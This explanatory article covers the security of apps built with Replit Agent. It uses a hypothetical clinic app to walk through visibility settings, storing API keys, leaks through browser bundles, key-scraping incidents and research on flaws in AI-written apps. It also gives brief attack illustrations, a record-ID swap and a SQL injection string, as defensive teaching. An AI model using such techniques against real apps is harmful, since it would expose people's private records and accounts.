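# Security of apps built on Replit: exposed secrets, public apps and security scanning

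## Who can see a Replit project and the app published from it

Replit is a browser-based service for building and publishing software. A user describes a program in ordinary language, and Replit Agent, the company's AI system, writes the code, runs it and changes it on request. Many of these users are not programmers and read little or none of the code, a practice called vibe coding. Replit also hosts the finished software, so an app can be published at a public web address without anyone having checked it. An app's safety depends largely on what a stranger can reach, and that depends first on a few settings that are easy to mix up.

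A hypothetical receptionist at a small clinic wants an appointment book app for the front desk. It should hold patient records, require a staff login and send reminders through a paid text-message service. She has never written code, so she has Agent build it.

### From a prompt to a web address

She starts by typing what she wants into a box in the Project Editor. Replit says Agent then writes the code and sets up the project while a live preview appears beside it. The project is the workspace that holds the app's source code, files and settings (older Replit documents call it a "repl"). The preview has its own web address, ending in .replit.dev, which Replit calls a development URL. According to Replit's *Development URLs*, this address works only while someone is actively working on the app, and it can change each time the project reopens.

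Publishing is a separate step. According to Replit's *Publishing*, Replit suggests a name ending in .replit.app, and the user chooses who may open the app and how its production database gets its first data, then presses Publish to put the app online. Visitors use the published app, a running copy separate from the project. Later edits to the project don't change the live app until the owner selects Republish, which puts the new version at the same address. This is convenient for testing, but a security hole fixed in the project stays open on the live app until the owner republishes.

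Both the preview and the published app run partly in the visitor's browser and partly on a server. The calendar's layout and the code that responds to clicks run in the browser, and anyone who can open the app can read that code with tools built into every major browser. The patient database, the staff password check and the request to the text-message service belong on the server, which sends visitors only the results. Agent decides where each piece of code goes, and a user who does not read code will not notice a mistake. If the code for sending reminders ended up in the browser, it could include the clinic's API key, the string that identifies its paying account to the text-message service. No setting that hides the project's source code would protect the key, because the app would still send that code to visitors.

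### Three settings that do not control one another

Replit handles access to a project's source code, its development address and its published app separately. Before Replit launched Deployments, its current hosting product, people hosted an app by sharing the address of the development environment, as the company explained at the launch. The public app was therefore the same thing as the work in progress. Now a project whose code strangers can't read can have a published app that anyone on the internet can open. This is the usual result when someone publishes from a personal workspace without changing the settings.

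| | Where the setting is | Present default | What a stranger gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Invite button in the Project Editor | Open to invited people and groups, and to members of the workspace that contains the project | No listing and no access |
| Development address | "Private preview", under Networking | Private | A demand to sign in; the running app if someone has turned the setting off |
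| Published app | "Sharing", in the Publishing tool | Public in a personal workspace; a private option in an organization workspace | The app itself, a password prompt or Replit's sign-in page, depending on the option |

The first two defaults are the same on every Replit plan. The third varies by workspace, which is almost the same as varying by plan.

**Source code.** According to Replit's *Project Visibility*, a project is visible only to the people and groups its owner invites, except that members of a workspace also get access to any project created in it. If a receptionist builds her app in a workspace that her clinic shares with an outside web designer, the designer can open the project without an invitation. According to Replit's page on access management, there is no platform-wide public listing of source code, and only people with access can see that the app exists.

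The owner gives each person or group one of four roles (Owner, Publisher, Editor or Read-only) and revokes access by changing the role to None. Everyone who can open the Project Editor can quickly check who else has access. Enterprise customers can add a person on a Viewer seat individually, according to a November 13 entry in Releasebot's *Replit Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's changelogs. The page describing these roles rules this out, so it is out of date for at least those customers.

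These permissions apply only to the project on Replit. Someone with access can still copy the code elsewhere, such as to a public code repository. Enterprise administrators can ban members from exporting the project as a ZIP file, but Replit warns that this does not block other ways of taking code out.

Replit's documentation now describes development URLs as "private by default". Visitors must sign in as the owner or an authorized collaborator to open the running app. If the owner turns off Private preview, anyone with the URL can open it.

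The word "preview" is slightly misleading for what that person reaches. When Replit introduced the sharing of whole Agent chats with teammates on October 23, 2026, it said that a shared chat includes its development URLs, which "open live servers, not isolated read-only previews", as copied by Releasebot. A visitor to the clinic's preview could fill in its forms and could perhaps read any records the receptionist had entered while testing. Testing with invented patients is sensible at this stage, whatever the setting.

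People usually turn the protection off because an outside service needs to reach the app. A clinic's text-message provider, for example, might report each delivery by sending a request to the app, and a private address would reject it. Replit offers external access tokens for this purpose, which the outside service includes in its requests. The token controls appear only after the app has first been published with private access, and a token made for the published app does not work on the development address. A token needs the same care as a password. Replit recommends the shortest workable expiry and prefers sending the token in a request header, because a web address containing a token can end up in logs and screenshots.

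On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require private development addresses for every project, including existing apps. Replit does not support private previews for mobile apps opened in Expo Go (an app for testing mobile apps), in simulators or in Replit's own mobile app.

Replit's documentation on private deployments lists four access options for a published app. With *Public*, anyone who has the address can open the app. With *Password protected*, anyone who has a shared password can open it, without a Replit account. *Workspace only* gives access to all the workspace's admins, members and viewers, and *Invite only* gives access to the owner, the admins, and the users and groups they have invited. Replit labels the last two "Private", and a visitor without access gets a Replit sign-in page before seeing any of the app.

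An app in a personal workspace defaults to Public, and an app in an organization workspace defaults to one of the private options. Builders should therefore expect Public when publishing from a personal workspace on Starter (the free plan), Core (the cheaper paid plan for individuals) or Pro (the next plan up). Pro subscribers should expect a private default only when publishing from an organization workspace.

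Enterprise administrators can also prevent members from publishing publicly unless they have an exception. Members can request one if administrators have enabled requests, and administrators can later revoke it. Unlike the rule on development addresses, this control doesn't change apps that are already published, so an administrator who turns it on still has to look for existing public apps.

### How the defaults reached their present state

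Advice about Replit's privacy settings goes out of date because the company has changed them several times. Many of the changes that look like new defaults only added new options.

In 2023 Replit projects were public by default, so outsiders could scrape API keys from them. Users had to pay to make projects private. In its privacy policy, Replit told users who did not want others to see their code that they could "upgrade to make that code private", according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry in an archive of companies' legal terms. Free accounts could not create private apps until January 9, 2026, according to Replit's changelog for that day. "Apps" there most likely means projects, since the free plan did not include private publishing until four months later.

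The January 2026 changelog announced an ability, but it does not establish when new projects stopped being public by default. An undated user forum post, *Privacy toggle missing on Web and unresponsive on Mobile App*, describes the option to make a project public disappearing from the web interface overnight. The user thought this was a bug or a forced restriction. The disappearance is consistent with Replit withdrawing public source code altogether, but one complaint is not enough to confirm that.

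Development addresses became private by default at some point that is also undated, but their history is clearer. An earlier version of Replit's *Development URLs* described them as "public to the web" by default and said owners could make them private. That version also mentions that Enterprise customers can require private addresses, an option introduced in Replit's changelog *May 23, 2025* (2025), so the default changed after that date. The same update extended the time a preview stays live after its owner closes the workspace from 20 seconds to 10 minutes, which at the time also meant that any leaked address stayed exposed for longer.

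Beginners could easily have missed this. Replit's introductory guide *Publish your app* called the preview a "private building environment" that no one else could access. Under the old default, that was true only as long as nobody else learned the address. The address contains a long identifier that is hard to guess, but people paste addresses into emails and chats. The newer default may not apply to projects from that period, so their owners should check the Private preview setting.

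For published apps, the dated changes all concern options or display:

- On July 11, 2025 Replit (2025) added visual indicators of whether a published app is public or private. They made a mistake easier to spot and changed nobody's access.
- Replit's *February 20, 2026* (2026) gave organizations the means to limit an app to their admins, members or viewers. The changelog also announced that Pro would replace the Teams plan, so older instructions that mention Teams now apply to a plan that Replit has retired.
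- On May 8, 2026 Replit extended private and password-protected publishing, until then confined to Pro and Enterprise, to Core and Starter.

The May 2026 change matters most to someone like the receptionist, who previously needed a more expensive plan to put her app behind Replit's sign-in page. Apps in a personal workspace still start out Public, though Replit's heading for the change, "Private publishing for everyone", could suggest otherwise to a hurried reader.

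### The setting for the clinic

Only staff need the appointment book. Patients get text messages and never open the app, so the public doesn't need access to it. If the receptionist left it on Public, only the staff login that Agent wrote would keep strangers out of the patient records, and nobody at the clinic can judge whether that login works.

Invite only fits the clinic best. Each of her colleagues would have to sign in twice, once to Replit and once to the clinic's app, but the second login is still needed because the app uses it to identify the member of staff and decide which records that person may see or change. A shared password would also be an improvement, and her colleagues wouldn't need Replit accounts, but people pass passwords around, and she would have to change it and tell everyone else each time someone left the clinic. Workspace only would let in every member of the workspace,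 including the outside web designer, who isn't entitled to see patient records. (In a personal workspace where she is the only member, Workspace only works exactly like Invite only.)

She should choose who can access the app before she first publishes it. According to Replit, changing access on a live app means unpublishing it, picking another option and publishing it again, and the front desk would have no appointment book in the meantime. If the clinic later wanted patients to book for themselves, Invite only would no longer be practical, and the records' safety would depend on the app's own login and rules.

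She should then test the result by opening the .replit.app address in a private browser window, or in another browser where nobody has signed in to Replit. She should see *Replit's* sign-in page. If she sees the clinic's own staff login instead, the app is open to the public, because a stranger can reach it and start probing it without signing in to Replit.

She should also test the .replit.dev address in a signed-out window while the project is open in her usual browser, because a preview that has shut down won't load for anyone, and she could mistake that for privacy. A signed-out visitor who opens the project's editor address should see no code. Signed-out tests can't distinguish Invite only from Workspace only, because both settings lead to the same sign-in page. To check which one is active, she needs a workspace member who is neither invited nor an admin to sign in and try to open the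 app.

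## Keeping API keys out of public code and the browser

In March 2023 someone using the name Discodtehe wrote on Discord that they had collected over 1,000 working OpenAI API keys from Replit after going through about half of the results. Replit projects were public by default at the time, so collecting the keys didn't require a break-in. Nobody confirmed the number, but in June 2023 Vice's *People Are Pirating GPT-4 By Scraping Exposed API Keys* reported that Discodtehe was giving away access to at least one stolen OpenAI account, which had a usage limit of $150,000.

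Discodtehe had set up a website on Replit where people could ask to join the account. Its membership rose from 27 to 40 in a day, and one screenshot showed $1,039.37 of usage that month. Moderators of the ChatGPT Discord server later banned Discodtehe. By then more than 800 people had been running up charges on compromised accounts, according to SoS-VO's *Cybercrooks Scrape OpenAI API Keys to Pirate GPT-4*.

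Replit's general counsel, Cecilia Ziniti, told Vice that some people accidentally wrote keys into their code instead of using Secrets, the company's storage tool, and that "users are responsible for safeguarding their own tokens". Replit already scanned projects for popular types of key, such as GitHub's, and she said the company would review this scanning so that it warned users about exposed ChatGPT tokens. OpenAI said it scanned big open repositories and revoked any keys it found. The stolen account still worked despite both companies' scans.

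Strangers can no longer browse new projects this way, but a key can still leak through the published app, a copy of the code or a colleague.

### How the Secrets tool works

Suppose the clinic's text-message provider issues the key `demo-4f9a27`. Agent could write it directly into the program:

```javascript
const smsKey = "demo-4f9a27";
```

Anyone who obtains this file also obtains the key. A safer version contains only a name:

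```javascript
const smsKey = process.env.SMS_API_KEY;
```

The second line reads an environment variable, a named value that a program receives from the system it runs on. Someone who copies the file learns that the app uses a text-message key, but not what the key is.

To supply the value, the receptionist opens Tools in the Project Editor, chooses Secrets and selects New Secret. She enters the name, `SMS_API_KEY`, in the "Key" box and the API key itself in the "Value" box. Replit encrypts the value with AES-256, a standard cipher, and passes it to the project's code as an environment variable. She may not need to open the tool, because Agent prompts for a key when it sets up an outside service and Replit stores that key in Secrets.

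The same tool has a Configurations section, which also provides environment variables but is meant for settings that aren't sensitive, and Replit warns against putting keys there. Apps published as Static Deployments can't use Secrets. They consist only of files sent to the visitor's browser, so they have no server to keep a key on. The appointment book therefore needs another type of deployment.

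Encryption protects the stored copy. The running program needs the key in readable form, and so do some of the people working on it. Replit's *Secrets* lists who can see what:

| Person | Sees the secret's name | Sees its value |
|---|---|---|
| Invited collaborator | Yes | Yes |
| Organization member with the Owner role | Yes | Yes |
| Organization member without the Owner role | Yes | Not in the tool, but can print it from the code |
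| Visitor to the project's cover page (a preview of the project) | No | No |
| Outsider who remixes (copies) the project | Yes | No |

An owner or collaborator who remixes their own project keeps the values of its secrets, while an outsider gets only the names and has to supply their own keys to make the copy work.

### Leaks that Secrets does not stop

A key is most exposed when it is in the code that the app sends to browsers, for example when the reminder feature contacts the text-message provider directly from the receptionist's browser. Storing the key in Secrets may not prevent this. Before an app goes live, a build tool usually packs the browser code into a few large files called bundles. Browser code can't read the server's environment variables, so the build tool may replace each reference to one with its actual value.

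Web frameworks try to include only environment variables whose names begin with a prefix such as `REACT_APP_` or `NEXT_PUBLIC_` in browser code. If Agent gives a private key a name like that, the build tool will publish it. A badly configured tool can also include variables without the prefix. One company told Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (*Keys on Doormats*, 2026) that an add-on had caused an exposure by copying every environment variable into the browser code, including private ones that the browser never used.

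Demir and colleagues had contacted that company after measuring how often working keys appear on live websites. They used TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds strings shaped like keys, to search recordings of about 10 million sites' landing pages. The recordings, made in September 2025, captured each page as it loaded in full. The researchers then tested the candidates for 14 services by sending those services harmless requests. Of roughly 2 million candidates, 1,748 were working keys. Most of the rest were tracking numbers and other strings that looked like GitHub tokens.

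The working keys included 181 for OpenAI and 99 for Twilio, which sends text messages for other businesses' apps. The working keys were found on 9,804 sites, because thousands of sites can use the same script containing a key. JavaScript files accounted for 84% of the exposures, and 62% of those were in bundles made by common build tools. On average, a key stayed exposed for 12 months.

The study covers the web in general and gives no leak rate for Replit apps. Working keys were rare among the sites examined, but the study reports its count as a minimum because it tested only 14 services and looked only at landing pages. It would have missed a key in a page that loads after a staff login. Its explanation of how keys leak is the most useful part for Replit users, because the same build tools are used everywhere. Reading the source code is not enough to rule out a leak, because a file containing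 only a variable's name can produce a bundle containing its value.

The remedy is to contact the provider from the server. The browser asks the clinic's own server to send a reminder, and the server adds the key and sends the request to the provider. OpenAI tells its customers to route requests through their own server for the same reason. Replit's *Security checklist* also rules out storing secrets in the browser's local or session storage.

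The receptionist can check this without reading code. She opens the published app, turns on the browser's developer tools, selects the Network panel and sends a reminder to her own phone. The request should go to the clinic's address, not the provider's. She can also search the loaded files for the first few characters of the key. If she finds them, the key has leaked. An empty search doesn't rule out a leak, because about a third of the exposed keys that Demir and colleagues found were encoded in a way that a plain search would miss.

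A key can also survive in version history. If Agent once wrote the key into a file and later replaced it with a variable, the earlier version still contains the key. freeCodeCamp's *How to Fix a Leaked API Key* explains that telling Git, the usual system for recording versions of code, to stop tracking a file affects only future versions. The clinic's web designer could look through the old versions, and so could anyone on the internet if someone copied the project and its history to a public repository. Rewriting the history doesn't change copies other people have already made. Revoking the key is more dependable because the key in those old versions then no longer works.

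Colleagues are harder to guard against, since they may need access to do their work. The web designer belongs to the clinic's workspace but isn't an Owner, so the Secrets tool shows him the secrets' names but not their values. He can still add a line of code that prints the key, so the receptionist should assume that anyone who can edit and run the project has it. She can limit editing access to people who need it and replace the key when one of them leaves. She can also give the project a test key with a small allowance and enter the real one under "Production app secrets" in the Publishing tool, where Replit keeps the published app's values. This reduces casual exposure, but someone who can change the published code could still make the app reveal the real key.

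In the last kind of leak, a stranger uses the key without seeing it. Suppose the server accepts reminder requests at `/api/send-reminder`. This address is a route, meaning an address where a server accepts one type of request. If the server doesn't check who sent a request, a stranger who finds the route can send requests to it without using the app's pages. The server adds the key each time, and the clinic pays. If the request also contains the phone number and the wording, the stranger can send any message to anyone in the clinic's name.

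Publishing the app as Invite only puts Replit's sign-in page in front of the route. The route should still check that each request comes from a logged-in member of staff, since hiding the "Send" button from everyone else is not enough. It is safer for the browser to send only an appointment number and for the server to look up the patient's phone number and write the message. Replit also recommends rate limiting, and its sample code allows each internet address 100 requests in 15 minutes. A clinic could set a much lower limit. An attacker with many internet addresses could get around it, so a spending cap is worth setting if the provider offers one.

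### What to do after a leak

Deleting an exposed key from the code doesn't disable any copies other people may have, but many website owners do nothing more. Two weeks after Demir and colleagues started emailing the sites they had identified, the number of keys still exposed had fallen by half, but the number that still worked had fallen by only about 26%.

For the clinic, the order should be:

1. **Revoke the old key** in the text-message provider's account settings. Reminders will stop until a new key is in place, which is usually better than leaving a stranger able to send them. The receptionist has to do this herself, since Replit leaves customers to rotate and revoke their credentials with outside services.
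2. **Replace it** with a new key, stored in Secrets, and check the production value as well. According to OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many AI models and publishes a setup guide for Replit, an owner can change a published app's key in the deployment settings without redeploying the code. If the old key leaked through the browser, the new one should stay out of the app until the code is fixed, because the same fault would publish it too.
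3. **Check usage** in the provider's records for messages that the clinic didn't send. She should also find out whether the key gave access to past messages. If it did, the leak may have exposed patients' phone numbers and appointment times as well as the clinic's money.
4. **Clean the code** and republish the app, then repeat the browser test on the live version.

The fourth step is easy to neglect once the emergency is over. When Demir and colleagues checked again about six months after their first emails, the number of reported keys that were publicly visible had risen from 706 to 1,019. They think website owners probably put keys back by accident.

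A leaked database password also needs to be replaced. Since August 2026, Replit has let owners regenerate the credentials of an eligible production database from the Database tool. Replit then updates the published app, but the owner has to update any outside program that uses the old password.

### Replit's automatic defences

Replit has added several protections against exposed keys, though not all have clear starting dates. Malcolm writes in *Keeping Your API Keys Safe*, an undated post on Replit's blog, that the company's partnership with OpenAI goes back to 2021. According to the post, Replit scans for exposed OpenAI keys, has them revoked and tells the user how to get a new one. That is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2023, when Discodtehe was finding working keys in bulk and Replit was promising to review its scanning. The partnership may have begun before the revocations did,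 or the scans may have missed many keys.

OpenAI now says it immediately disables any key it detects on the public internet. KeyDrop, a research project that searches the internet for exposed keys, can report them automatically to Google, OpenAI and Stripe, but Amazon, Microsoft, GitLab and PayPal had no way to receive automatic reports, according to Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*. The receptionist shouldn't assume that her text-message provider will notice a leak before she does.

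A second defence, a scanner that Replit had introduced by May 2024, works earlier, when someone pastes a key into a file. It runs in the user's browser and compares pasted text with known key formats. If it finds a match, it holds the key back and offers to store it in Secrets, which keeps the key out of the file and its history. Replit credited the scanner with stopping more than 500 keys. It can miss a key in an unfamiliar format, and the user can dismiss the warning and paste the key anyway.

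People who build with Agent are more likely to paste a key into the chat. By January 2026, Replit was checking prompts for keys and directing users to Secrets, according to its *Built-In Security for every Stage*. Users shouldn't rely on this check, since Replit says Agent can use a key without seeing it in plain text. Replit also scans code for keys written into files, including in the pre-publication scan that *From idea to (secure) app* (Li, 2025) announced in May.

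Replit AI Integrations, available by January 9, 2026, lets apps use AI models through accounts that Replit manages, without API keys of their own. On paid plans, Agent uses it by default when someone asks for an AI feature, although organizations on Pro and Enterprise have to turn it on first. The user has no OpenAI key to leak, but Replit charges the usage to the user's credits, so an unprotected route can still run up a bill.

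This wouldn't cover the clinic's text messages. Replit's connectors link accounts at some outside services to the project without the user handling a key. If Replit has no connector for the clinic's provider, the receptionist will still have to protect a key.

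## What researchers found in AI-built apps, and who is responsible

In May 2026 RedAccess, an Israeli cybersecurity company, told reporters that it had found thousands of AI-built apps whose data anyone could open. Finding them took little skill because Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify let customers host apps on the companies' own domains. The researchers searched Google and Bing for those domains along with other terms.

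Two outlets interviewed the company's chief executive, Dor Zvi. The numbers in Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* and WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* look alike but count different things:

| | Axios | WIRED |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" | Thousands of apps |
| Meaning of the figure 5,000 | Assets containing sensitive corporate data | Apps with virtually no security or login |
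| Number exposing sensitive data | About 5,000 | Close to 2,000 |
| Share | 1.3% of the public assets | About 40% of the unprotected apps |

The same 5,000 apps can't fit both descriptions. RedAccess may have picked out 5,000 suspicious apps from the 380,000 assets and confirmed private data in 2,000 of them, or about 0.5% of the assets, but neither outlet explains the difference. WIRED's 40% is a share of apps that already lacked protection, so it doesn't measure how likely an AI-built app is to leak data.

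Neither outlet gives a figure for Replit alone or links any of the leaking apps it describes to Replit, so RedAccess's search doesn't show how Replit compares with the other three.

RedAccess contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps, who confirmed that data had been exposed. Its other examples, including a hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, are less certain. WIRED could not confirm that the data in the apps it reviewed was genuine, and Wix, which owns Base44, said two of them looked like test sites or contained AI-generated data.

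Many of these apps had no login, and others let anyone sign in with any email address. Making the clinic's appointment book invite-only would protect it from this kind of search.

### What five coding agents got wrong

An app meant for outside users needs protection in its own code. In December 2025 Tenzai, a security start-up, had five AI coding agents (Replit, Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Devin) each build the same three web apps. It found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 apps, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*.

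The prompts specified the required functions and technologies but gave no security instructions, according to the summary of a Tenzai talk published by AppSec Day Israel (2026). Tenzai examined the code with static analysis, which searches for dangerous patterns without running the code, and had AI agents attack the running apps. People then checked every finding. The summary gives a total of 70, one more than the earlier count.

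Replit's three apps had 13 of the original 69 flaws. Cursor's and Codex's apps also had 13 each, Devin's had 14 and Claude Code's had 16. With only three apps per agent, these differences are too small to support a ranking. Tenzai researcher Ori David told Holmes and McLaughlin that "we don't really have a winner" (*Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*).

None of the apps had an exploitable SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker run database commands through a form. None had an exploitable cross-site scripting flaw either, which lets an attacker plant code that runs in other visitors' browsers. Both flaws have standard defences, and the agents mostly used them.

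The agents did worse when the right answer depended on the app. Four of the five built apps that let shoppers order a negative quantity, and three allowed products with a negative price, because the prompts hadn't ruled these out. All five also failed a test designed to invite server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the app's server contact an address of the attacker's choice.

The agents usually left out protections that nobody had asked for. Prakash's *Vibe Coding Security* notes that none of the 15 apps defended against cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request. None set security headers, which tell browsers to block certain attacks. The agents also didn't limit repeated login attempts, so an attacker could keep guessing passwords.

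The agents handled basic authorization rules, which set what each visitor may see or change, but struggled as the rules became more complex. Tenzai had given them clear and detailed guidance on authorization, so vague prompts don't explain their mistakes.

### How a patient could open someone else's record

Suppose the clinic later lets patients log in to read their own records. One patient's record is at an address ending in `/records/41`. She changes 41 to 42 and reads another patient's record. The app has authenticated her, meaning it has confirmed who she is, but it has not checked whether she is allowed to see record 42. This flaw is called broken authorization, or broken access control.

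The fault can be as small as a missing condition in a database query:

```javascript
// Any logged-in patient can read any record
db.query("SELECT * FROM records WHERE id = $1",
  [recordId]);

// A patient can read only her own record
db.query("SELECT * FROM records WHERE id = $1 AND patient_id = $2",
  [recordId, session.patientId]);
```

Both queries are safe from SQL injection because they keep the visitor's input separate from the database command. That defence is the same in every app, so an AI model can learn it from many examples. But whether this patient may read record 42 depends on the clinic's rules.

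The server has to take the patient's identity from her login session, since she could alter a patient number sent by her browser. Long random record numbers would only make other addresses harder to guess. Staff need their own rules, since a receptionist may need to see appointment times but not a doctor's notes.

The receptionist can test this without reading code. She creates accounts for two invented patients, logs in as one and tries to open the other's record by entering its web address. The app should refuse to show it. She should also have someone test whether one patient can change or delete the other's record, because the server may handle those requests separately and check permissions on only some of them.

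### How common the flaws are

Tenzai's experiment shows which mistakes agents make, but 15 test apps can't show how common those mistakes are on the web. Larger studies come closer, but many are by companies that sell security products or services, as Tenzai does. These include RedAccess, Escape, Invicti and Veracode. Their findings may still be correct, but their commercial interest is a good reason to look closely at what they counted.

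Escape scanned 5,600 published apps and reported more than 2,000 serious vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets and 175 instances of personal data, including medical records. Escape's *Methodology* lists about 4,000 apps from Lovable, about 449 from Create.xyz, about 159 from Base44, and smaller numbers from Vibe Studio and Bolt.new, but none from Replit.

Escape found 2,000 flaws in 5,600 apps, but it didn't count how many apps were affected, and one app can have many flaws. About one in three apps would be affected if each flawed app had one flaw, but only 200 apps, or under 4%, if each had ten. The true share could also be higher than one in three, because Escape used a cautious scan that avoided disruptive attacks and missed some flaws. The company drew many of the apps from launch directories and online communities, so they may not be typical. It also left out sites it could identify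 as health-related, which would have excluded the clinic's.

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied a random sample of 200 published apps with public source code whose developers had relied almost entirely on Claude Code or Lovable. AI agents audited the code and sent harmless test attacks, and people reviewed the flaws that remained. The researchers found 1,186 flaws, with at least one in 91% of the apps and an average of about 6.5 per affected app. They rated about two-thirds of the flaws critical or high severity. In one healthcare provider's platform, broken access control exposed a large amount of customer information.

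This is the best evidence here that flaws are widespread, but it doesn't mean that 91% of the apps were leaking data. The researchers did not study Replit apps, so it also gives no rate for them.

Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) describes 20,656 apps that the company generated by sending prompts directly to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None were made with Replit Agent, and nobody had put them into use. Static analysis tools raised many alerts, but when the researcher checked a few dozen of the most serious by hand, only a handful were real.

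Manual review found that models repeatedly used the same passwords and secrets in unrelated apps, and 1,182 of the apps contained the string "supersecretkey". Many apps sign a small token to remember who has logged in. If an attacker can guess the signing secret, they can forge a token that identifies them as an administrator. The researcher did this in one restaurant app and got into the admin dashboard.

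Some apps also came with sample accounts, such as admin@example.com with the password "password". The receptionist should have Agent remove any sample accounts and replace any predictable signing secret with a long random one stored in Secrets.

### Whether newer models write safer code

Invicti concluded that AI-written code had improved. Its researcher found far fewer SQL injection and cross-site scripting flaws than he expected, especially from the larger models. Three years earlier, a colleague had found that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, often ignored security.

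The average pass rate in Veracode's tests barely changed, from 55% in its first report to 56% in July 2026, according to its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*.

The companies tested different things. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test that gives each model 80 short tasks in four programming languages. In each task, the model completes a function from a written description, and Veracode's static analysis tool checks the result for one of four kinds of flaw. Because Veracode repeats the same test, its results are better for judging a trend than Invicti's looser comparison, but they cover only a narrow part of security.

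Results also varied widely by type of flaw. In 2026 the models passed 83% of the SQL injection tasks but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting. The low score seems to conflict with Tenzai's finding of no exploitable cross-site scripting in 15 complete apps. Tenzai noticed that the agents often failed to clean up visitors' input but used web frameworks that made it harmless. Veracode's isolated functions may fail because they lack that protection, which would explain much of the disagreement, but neither company has tested this.

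Models released in 2026 still produce insecure code. GPT-5.5 led Veracode's July security tests with 68%, while GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 each scored 62%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 reasoning models had scored 70–72%. Veracode tested the models alone, without the extra tools and checks that a product such as Replit Agent can add, and the results don't cover models released since July.

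Complete agents also did poorly in security tests. SusVibes is a benchmark of 200 coding tasks covering 77 kinds of vulnerability. The best-performing agent in Zhao (2025) produced working code for 57% of the tasks but secure code for only 11.8%. In March 2026 Endor Labs (2026), another security company, reported that GPT-5.4 produced secure code for 17.3% of the tasks in an extended version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code for 84.4% of the tasks but secure code for only 7.8%.

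Models have become fairly good at avoiding some textbook flaws, but there is little sign that their code is becoming more secure in general. Veracode's four categories don't include authorization, so its results don't measure whether newer models are less likely to write apps that expose records to users who shouldn't see them.

Asking for secure code helps, but it is uncertain how much. Tenzai tried adding general security instructions, having an agent add security requirements to the prompt, and having the coding agent review its own work. These methods fixed many but not all of the problems. Deng and colleagues found that better prompts and a security-hardened agent setup reduced flaws without eliminating them. Zhao found a smaller benefit from hints about likely flaws, which raised the share of secure code by only about three percentage points and sometimes made the code work less well.

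### The dispute over responsibility

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to RedAccess that "public apps being accessible on the internet is expected behavior" and that users can change their privacy settings with one click. He has a reasonable case, since many apps are supposed to be public and Replit can't always tell a confidential staff rota from a sample one. He also complained that RedAccess had contacted Replit less than 24 hours before going to the press and hadn't given it a list of affected users.

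Replit takes the same position in its shared responsibility model. It takes responsibility for the security of Agent, the platform and the infrastructure. Users own and are responsible for the code Agent generates, and they decide who should have access. For example, only a clinic knows whether its receptionist should see medical notes, so Replit can't write that rule for it.

Replit takes on some security work that it can do for every app at once. *Security vulnerabilities across the internet* (Kennedy, October 2026) describes the company patching infrastructure, blocking attacks and notifying owners who needed to republish.

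"I don't think it's feasible to educate the whole world around security," Zvi told Axios, adding that his mother builds apps with Lovable and wouldn't think about access rules. If most people keep the default setting, the company that chooses it decides how many apps are public. Zvi compared the leaks to those from Amazon's S3 storage service, where customers had misconfigured their storage but many security specialists also blamed Amazon's confusing settings. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* reported that 35,578 of 37,571 Grok-built apps found by researchers could be opened without signing in, although most were games, landing pages and calculators.

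Zvi has the better argument on visibility. Changing a live app's visibility takes more than one click, because the user has to unpublish the app and publish it again. Users also had less choice than Masad suggested, because he posted on May 7, 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), the day before Replit extended private publishing to its cheaper plans. Apps in personal workspaces are still public by default.

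A private default would not fix broken authorization, though, because an app for patients has to let patients in. Replit advises users to explain their access rules to Agent and to read the code it writes, especially the parts that handle logins and data. Explaining the rules is useful, but the agents Tenzai tested made authorization mistakes even with detailed guidance, and the receptionist can't check the code. The advice to read the code is the weakest part of Replit's position, because it makes people responsible for checking work they chose Replit to avoid doing.

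Lovable had a similar dispute in 2025 over CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Many Lovable apps let the visitor's browser query a database directly and rely on rules called row-level security to limit which rows each visitor can reach. According to the entry, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), inadequate rules let strangers read or change data in generated sites without logging in. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

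Lovable disputes the entry, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. The catalogue lists the flaw under Lovable's name but includes the objection, so the listing doesn't settle who was at fault. The argument for blaming Lovable is that its tool made the same mistake for many customers, most of whom had no reason to know the rules existed.

The leaks continued while the two sides disagreed. In November 2026, *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that researchers had found about 4,000 of 159,041 apps built with Lovable, or roughly 2.5%, were leaking data.

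Under Replit's responsibility model, the clinic would have to lead the response to a leak caused by its app's code, even if Agent had written every line. Replit would handle a fault in its own platform.

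## Running Replit's security scans and reading the results

In May 2025 Replit introduced a security scan that users could run before publishing. It used the free edition of Semgrep, a static analysis program. Li says Replit chose about 200 of Semgrep's rules to suit the code Agent writes. The rules covered Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, along with keys and passwords written into files. The scan also flagged outdated dependencies, which are packages of other people's code that an app relies on. Users could click a button to have Agent fix the problems. According to DeLancey's *Product Engineers Should Ship Fast AND Secure Vibe Generated Code*, Replit offered the scan only on certain plans.

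Replit has since added scans that use AI models and scans that probe the running app, but Semgrep still does part of the work.

### What a static rule can find

Suppose Agent wrote this line to fetch a patient's record:

```javascript
db.query("SELECT * FROM records WHERE id = " + req.query.id);
```

The last part, `req.query.id`, is whatever the visitor typed into the web address. If she types 41, the database returns record 41. In a SQL injection attack, she types `41 OR 1=1` instead, and the database runs the extra words as part of the command. Because 1 always equals 1, it returns every record the clinic has.

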